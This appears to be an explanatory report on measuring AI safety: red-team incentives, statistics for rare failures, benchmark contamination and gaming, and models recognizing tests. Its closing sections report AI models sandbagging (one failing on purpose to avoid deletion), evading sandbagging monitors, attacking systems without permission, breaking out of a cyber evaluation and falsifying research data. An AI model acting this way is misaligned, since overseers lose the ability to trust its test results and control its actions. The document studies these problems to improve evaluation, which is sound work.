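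*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines a fixed set of harmful requests with rewards for success. In this proposal, experts write a representative set of requests before testing begins. Testers can word the requests however they like, and the developer records how long they spend on each one they get the model to fulfil. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, while bounty hunters earn money only for the requests they get fulfilled. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they would then profit if weak attacks led to a release.

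Testers get a bonus because bored testers would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But testers can choose the easiest requests first, so Clymer and colleagues offer the option of scoring each tester by their weakest category. A tester who gets 30 fraud requests and no hacking requests fulfilled would then score 0, while one who gets 10 of each would score 10.

### When one success is enough

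Paying for rare successes makes sense when testers are trying to find out whether a weakness exists, because one success that other people can reproduce is enough to show that it does. In a later Gray Swan competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. NIST reports that they found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models.

An attacker may also need only one success. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) argues that a low success rate can therefore be falsely reassuring. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success as well:

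$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{\text{total cost of all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs \$1, an attacker will spend \$100 on average for each success. But an attacker who spends \$100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, and would need to spend about \$300 for a 95% chance.

In one of Irregular's tests of an advanced model's hacking ability, the model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs, at \$3.81 per run, or \$224 per success. On a harder challenge that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at \$40.18 per run, or \$965 per success. Irregular says that challenges with such manageable costs should count as practically solved.

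Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need more detailed ones. The arithmetic is sound, but the second figure may be very uncertain. Irregular doesn't state the number of runs, and one success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could range from about \$190 to \$38,000.

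Cost per success includes the cost of failed attempts, which a list of successful attacks leaves out, but it is still vulnerable to the winner's curse. A prompt that succeeds in two of its first ten \$1 attempts appears to cost \$5 per success, but if its true success rate is 1%, it actually costs \$100. The estimate should therefore come from fresh trials too, and it should include people's time. The Gray Swan challenge paid less than \$3 in prizes per break, but most participants won nothing, so an attacker who had to pay for everyone's time would have spent far more.

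Expected cost is most useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. For a government agency attacking one well-defended system, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more, because a single failure could alert the defenders and close off the route. Prices fall over time, so Irregular suggests reporting the amount of computing used as well as its cost in dollars.

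If a model never succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no figure. Irregular advises evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after \$10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than one abandoned after \$2.

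## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be measured?

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 independent red-team prompts and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

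If a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. A model with that failure rate would fail about 5,700 times in a million similar requests. If it passes 2,100 prompts without a failure, the bound falls to 0.14%. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of prompts. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the rule for medical research in 1983.

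The rule applies to independent trials. If the 520 prompts consisted of 52 groups of ten paraphrases, and the model always handled all ten prompts in a group the same way, the evaluator would have only 52 independent trials and a bound of about 6%.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, a worrying rate $p_u$ and a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds of the worrying rate by the likelihood ratio:

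$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is a worrying 0.1% as if it is an acceptable 0.05%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to only 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to 7%.

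| Worrying rate (acceptable rate is half) | Chance that 520 prompts find no failure | Likelihood ratio from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | About 460 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | About 46,000 |

Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is one with no failures, so an evaluator who knows how many prompts they can run can calculate the ceiling from the formula. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about one in 72,000. An evaluator who has to rule out such a rate needs another kind of evidence.

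The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio then has to fall to 0.01, which takes about 914 clean prompts for a worrying failure rate of 1% and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security firm, but anyone can check the algebra. The results depend on which two failure rates the evaluator compares. The ratio of 0.77 is close to 1 partly because 0.1% and 0.05% are close. The same run of 520 clean prompts is more than 140 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at a rate of 1%.

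In one of Kaur's comparisons, where the worrying failure rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and even one failure is fewer than expected. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh evidence of a worrying rate.

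A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the test would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose a team of expert attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is $0.1/0.9$, or 0.11. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide that much evidence at a worrying failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team can also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio after a failed attack is only 0.67.

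To use this calculation, the evaluator has to know how often the team succeeds against each kind of model. That requires testing the team on a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur says developers almost never report the results. The campaign also counts as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier replies.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

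A failure can be rare because few requests cause it or because a request causes it only occasionally. A test that collects one answer per request will usually miss the occasional failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many it misses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent five small open models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always picking the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

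| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed how two of the models ranked against each other. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied with one answer per request. With more answers, Llama had fewer affected requests than Qwen until about 1,000 answers per request, and more after that. The other three models ended in the same order as they began.

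An automated judge produced these figures, so some may include false alarms. Even one random false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would make 63% of requests appear to produce a failure in a model that never failed. The result for Olmo suggests the judge did better than that on Olmo's answers, but it may have done worse on another model's.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A developer can't send every request 10,000 times, and a released model will receive many requests that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest request in a much larger set. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It has five steps:

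1. Estimate the probability $p$ that each test request produces the forbidden output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests expected after release.
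5. Convert the score at that point back to a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of causing a failure ($10^{-8}$), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance ($10^{-6}$). Increasing the number of requests tenfold multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −8 to −6. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase will do the same.

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest request | Source |
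|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4.5}$, or about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-3.4}$, or about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

The forecast therefore gives a warning even if the developer never sees a failure. The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which may be high even when each request looks safe. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

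Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

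The forecasts' average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Such errors may not matter much when both the forecast and the true probability are negligible, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But any single forecast a developer relies on may be one of those that were far off.

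In most of these tests, the researchers also calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling answers and judging whether they were harmful. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

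Forecasts can also help testers search for failures. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could generate more attacks with a cheaper model or fewer with a more expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the more common winner would have been right in 54%. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by a factor of more than 100.

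### Sampling where failures are common

Forecasting needs a failure probability for each tested request, and measuring a small one directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They collect answers from a substitute model that fails more often, then give each answer a weight that corrects for the difference between the models. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

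where $k$ is the number of answers, $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the tested model would give answer $x_i$, $Q(x_i)$ is the probability that the substitute would give it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The tested model gives it 0.01% of the time and the substitute gives it 20% of the time, so that answer's weight is $0.0001/0.2$, or 0.0005. In 1,000 answers from the substitute, about 200 will be harmful, and the estimate is $200 \times 0.0005/1000$, or 0.01%. Its standard error is about 6% of the estimate. If the evaluator had collected 1,000 answers from the tested model instead, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would have been 90%.

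Real savings are smaller because harmful answers take many forms, and the substitute may rarely produce some of them. Suppose the tested model also gives an unusual harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the substitute gives it 0.02% of the time. The tested model's true failure rate is now 0.02%, and the unusual answer has a weight of 0.5. The unusual answer has an 82% chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, in which case the estimate will be about 0.01%, half the true rate. If it appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.06%, three times the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many runs of the test, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably get a number that is too low.

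In tests on StrongREJECT and on two undesirable tendencies, flattery and making things up, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviour. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate is weakest for very rare failures, because the researchers had only 10,000 direct samples to compare with. A request with a one in 10,000 probability of failure has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 samples. The researchers left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison. They also report some estimates as low as a few in a trillion, which are too low to confirm with any practical amount of direct sampling.

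Rewording a request often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts.

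An evaluator needs access to the tested model's weights to use this version of importance sampling. Outside testers who can only send requests through a company's website or programming interface would need the company to run it for them.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on through six levels, then one case in a million reaches the last. In general, if $s$ is a score that measures how close a case is to the event, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are rising levels of that score, the probability of reaching the last level is

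$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\,P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

Adaptive splitting sets the levels as it runs. The evaluator scores a random sample of cases and sets the first level so that a fixed share of them reach it. The procedure discards the cases below that level, copies the others to restore the original number, and makes many small random changes to the copies. It accepts a change only if the case stays above the level, and it favours changes that keep the case typical of the original population. It repeats this with higher levels until it reaches the event. The evaluator then multiplies the shares together to estimate the event's probability.

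Small random changes are hard to make to text because replacing one word can change the whole meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The score measures how close the model is to choosing a particular next word (or part of a word).

With 40% of cases kept at each level, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. Each level uses 2,000 cases and 900 rounds of changes, so measuring one event takes about 40 million scores. But each score requires only the model's last calculation, so the total takes far less computation than running the whole model on billions of texts.

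Errors can compound across the levels. If each of 23 shares is 10% too high, the final estimate is about nine times the true value. The method also depends on a statistical description of which activations are typical. If that description is wrong, it may explore activations that no real text would produce, or miss some that real text would.

Parulekar and Liu tested adaptive splitting on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any current product. They estimated the chance that random input would make a model choose a given next word, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton had already measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%.

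Two rival methods, which used importance sampling on the input text, often found no cases of the rarest events and gave estimates of zero. Another, QLD, rarely did this but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Adaptive splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some of its estimates were far too low. The experiment did not test harmful behaviour, so it is only a first step towards using the method in safety tests.

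### When an underestimate costs more than an overestimate

Which of these methods is best depends on how the evaluator scores their errors. Squared error is a poor choice for rare events. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of one in 100,000, even though zero would mean the event can't happen. Other common error measures become infinite when an estimate is zero, so a single zero makes a method's average error meaningless.

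Parulekar and Liu propose a loss with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. If $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate, the loss is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Raising $\alpha$ increases the loss for errors near zero, and so penalizes underestimates more. The researchers also rescale the loss so that an estimate wrong by a factor of ten gets about the same loss for a common event as for a rare one. The table gives the rescaled loss with $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore.

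| $\alpha$ | Loss if the estimate is ten times too high | Loss if the estimate is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two mistakes count equally. Parulekar and Liu suggest this setting for comparing methods in research, about 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. A separate, optional setting gives the rarest events more weight in the average, although their true probabilities are the least certain.

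For any $\alpha$, a correct estimate has zero loss and any other estimate, including an exaggerated one, has a positive loss. But $\alpha$ can change which of two imperfect methods has the lower average loss. Suppose method A is exactly right for three out of four events and ten times too low for the fourth, while method B is always four times too high. A has the lower average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ (0.74 against 1.00), but B has the lower one at $\alpha = 2$ (0.64 against 1.67).

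The same reversal happened in the experiments. At $\alpha = 1.5$, adaptive splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD did better because its overestimates avoided the larger penalty. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer to overestimate, but QLD might raise too many false alarms for a developer deciding which of 500 possible weaknesses to investigate.

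However, an accidental overestimate is a poor safety margin, because the developer doesn't know how large it is. QLD's overestimate grew as events became rarer. A cautious developer could instead multiply every estimate from the more accurate method by a fixed safety factor, and say so in the report.

### The inputs and the judge

Each of these estimates applies only to a particular population of inputs. Suppose a model fails whenever a user writes in a certain language, which accounts for 2% of real requests and none of the test. The test would find no failures whether it had 520 prompts or 520,000, and the rule of three would give a bound far below the true rate of 2%. Extreme-value forecasting would extend a pattern found in other languages. Importance sampling would give accurate probabilities only for requests in those other languages, and adaptive splitting would search only those requests.

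The published checks provide little evidence about such changes. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model after its release. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. A developer could run a harder check by making a forecast from one month's requests and comparing it with the next month's results. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when the developer can see how requests are changing.

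The judge's false alarms also matter more as failures become rarer. If a model's true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Missing half the failures of each kind would make the estimate too low by only a factor of two.

After importance sampling, people checking the judge's verdicts should start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights, because one mistake there can change the estimate a lot. Even with a perfect judge, the estimate reflects only the model's behavior during the test, which may differ from its behavior in use if the model can recognize that it is being tested.

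## What happens when developers or models know the test?

Suppose a developer reports that its model fixed 400 of the 500 software bugs in a public benchmark. The published fixes may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar bugs in the same format, which can raise the score without making the model much better at other programming. The developer may also have tested 20 versions of the model and published only the best result. Or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Replacing the 500 bugs with new ones of the same kind would address only the contamination.

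### Leaks, targeted training and selective publication

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its bugs from public code that many AI developers also train on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Some of the benchmark's automated checks also depend on details that the problem description leaves out, so a model that has seen the fix has an unfair advantage.

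Leaked answers don't always change a score much. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a model may come across the answers while searching. Anthropic found 11 problems that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way, removed the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still solved eight of them, and their overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

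Training aimed at a type of task is harder to detect than contamination, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) proves that the usual rules generally create a competition with no stable outcome. Suppose company A's model is slightly better than company B's, and first place is worth \$10 million more than second. B can take the lead by spending \$1 million on training for the benchmark, and A can take it back by spending a little more. Eventually B can't profit from another increase and does better to spend nothing. A can then stop spending too, which gives B a reason to start again.

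One remedy, called tune-before-test, is for the evaluator to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Extra practice by the developer then makes little difference, because each further step of training helps less than the one before. In a case study, the evaluator trained for 3,000 steps, and a developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. But the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to train a model whose weights are private. The result also applies to a specially trained version of the model, which is a serious drawback in a safety test because the extra training could change what the model refuses to do.

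Selective publication can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the test. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. According to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. The highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck, a problem known as the winner's curse, and hiding the questions wouldn't have prevented it. *CapBencher*, which proposes a safer way to publish benchmarks, notes that developers can also overfit to a hidden test by repeatedly submitting models and learning from the scores. An evaluator can reduce both problems by limiting submissions and publishing every score.

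### Why developers neglect untested tasks

A benchmark can be free of all these problems and still give developers no reason to work on abilities it leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game with three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer studies both and decides what kind of model to build.
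3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the model's score.

The developer wants the highest score. The evaluator wants a model that is useful to society, which the researchers measure as

$$u(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is the importance of that task in real use. Neither side necessarily knows every task that matters.

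Suppose a developer has 100 days to work on ten equally important tasks, and the score on each task is the square root of the number of days spent on it. If the evaluator publishes a test with four of the tasks, the developer will spend 25 days on each of the four and none on the others. The model will average 5 on the test but only 2 across all ten tasks. If the developer had spent 10 days on every task, that overall average would have been about 3.2.

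The researchers prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society, because an omitted task could always matter enough to justify a different model. This is a worst-case result, and the loss may be small in practice if work on the tested tasks also improves the untested ones.

The evaluator can do better by selecting tasks secretly and at random. It waits until the developer has built the model, then draws one task from those it knows. To get the best expected score, the developer has to weight each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to test it. A developer who considers all ten tasks equally likely will spend 10 days on each. This works even if the evaluator knows only four of the tasks, provided the developer doesn't know that. If the developer correctly guesses which four, it will neglect the other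 six, as before.

The loss to society under random selection is at most

$$4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task, and $\tilde\pi$ is the set of weights the developer gives to the tasks. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 if the developer's expectations match the tasks' real importance, and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The guarantee therefore depends on the developer's beliefs, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge aren't always measurable or consistent.

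### Secrecy wears off

A score based on one random task is very noisy. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks, the variance of the average score is roughly $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But a larger draw also teaches the developer more about what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds and reveals them afterwards, the loss in round $t$ is at most

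$$\Delta_t \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

where $N$ is the total number of tasks. This result assumes that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. The formula treats those beliefs as worth $N$ observations, so $kt/(kt+N)$ is the weight the developer gives to what it has since seen. A developer that was quicker to abandon its original beliefs would specialize sooner.

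With 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the bound is $0.04B$ after one round and $0.36B$ after ten. By round 34 it exceeds $B$, the largest possible loss, so it is no longer informative. (Truong and colleagues write that the loss itself tends towards $4B$, which can't be right. A tighter version of their proof would replace the 4 with a 2, but that bound would also be uninformative from round 100.) The table shows the trade-off if the model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

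| Tasks drawn per round | Approximate standard error of the score | Round from which the bound gives no information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 334 |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 34 |
| 100 | 2 points | 4 |

The evaluator can counter the leak by looking for gaps in its own test, using audits and reports from users, and shifting weight to the tasks it has neglected. If it shifts a share $\rho$ of the weight each round, the researchers' suggested number of tasks is

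$$k^* = \frac{\sigma\rho N}{\sqrt{\rho N} - \sigma}$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, with $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $N = 1000$, this gives about two tasks per round. The standard error would be 14 percentage points, far too large for most leaderboards. The number of tasks is so small because the formula simply adds the variance of the score to the estimated loss. An evaluator who needs stable rankings should give the variance more weight and accept faster leakage.

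The researchers also simulated the game with data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of these, which covered only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the four missing skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. When selection was secret, a developer who knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. In a simulation of 200 rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected its test at a rate of 10% or 20% per round, the loss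 peaked and then fell. The simulation took the skills from real test results but the developer's behaviour from the theory, so it is weak evidence about how real companies would respond.

### Private tests and public ones

Private tests protect against contamination as well as specialization, but they are hard to keep private. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, so the company can record the whole test the first time the evaluator runs it.

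Public tests let outsiders find errors in the answer key, reproduce the results and check whether the questions measure what the evaluator claims. With a private test, they have to trust the evaluator, who may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the test questions, the models of Scale's customers may score higher than they should.

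In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions and answers private while publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, comes close to this. Here is how the SAT compares with three AI tests.

| Test | Hidden | Public | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
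| HELM, from Stanford | Very little | Questions, model outputs and scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |
| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Outsiders can't check the results |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images | Protocols, measures and detailed results | Outsiders know little about the specific tasks |
| SAT | Questions in current use | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Would fail if test-takers could record every question |

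Evaluators can also retire questions regularly and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can look for errors. Publishing them also shows developers what kinds of task the evaluator chooses, so the new questions should cover more than the old ones. *CapBencher* proposes publishing a benchmark without fully revealing its answers, so that anyone can still run it. An evaluator who can't publish even old questions, perhaps because they are dangerous, could let an independent auditor inspect them in confidence.

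### When a model recognizes a test

Even if the developer has never seen a test, the model may recognize that it is being tested. An implausible story, a fake company or an unusually tidy set of files might reveal the test. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It doesn't require consciousness. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses this case to explain that a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

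One sign of evaluation awareness is a comment about testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that such comments rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI later wrote that during training aimed at improving capabilities, some models' reasoning about grading became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model was treating a situation as a test.

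More recent rates are higher, but they come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found comments about testing in 41.1% of Astra's responses, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at its maximum reasoning setting.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

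In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They show models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and ask questions about where each came from. They report the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

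These measurements are sensitive to method. Questions that showed one model could spot tests sometimes left another scoring little better than chance. Every model was more likely to judge a transcript as real use if a Claude model had produced it, so the mix of transcripts could change the ranking. The benchmark measures only whether a model can spot a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility or acts on it.

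### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic tested whether recognizing a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behavior by suppressing internal signals associated with that recognition. The company found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful instructions, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Another explanation is that asking whether a request is a test helps the model notice misuse, as it would with real users.

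Other evidence suggests that the effect can be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites a study by Nayan and others in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. A 41% rate of comments about testing therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the results are wrong.

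Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked software projects it had no permission to attack, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the results are weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their permissions. METR found in August 2026 that agents that had broken out of a cyber evaluation acted mainly to learn how they were being scored.

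### What a clean result is worth

A model that recognizes a test of dangerous capabilities could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. When testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. That experiment doesn't show that Astra hides underperformance without instructions.

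A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model might be sandbagging. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a model, one that passed the strong test had a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that half of all dangerous models would recognize the test and hide their abilities. The test would then flag only 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and a model that passed would have a 7.1% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 4.8% limit for release, so the test would be useless to the developer, who would withhold the model whether it passed or failed.

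In this example, the test loses its value once about 29% of dangerous models would sandbag. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help, because a model that hides its ability on one can hide it on all of them.

Good results on behavioural tests have a similar weakness. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognized that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar judgement by Apollo about Claude Opus 4.6.

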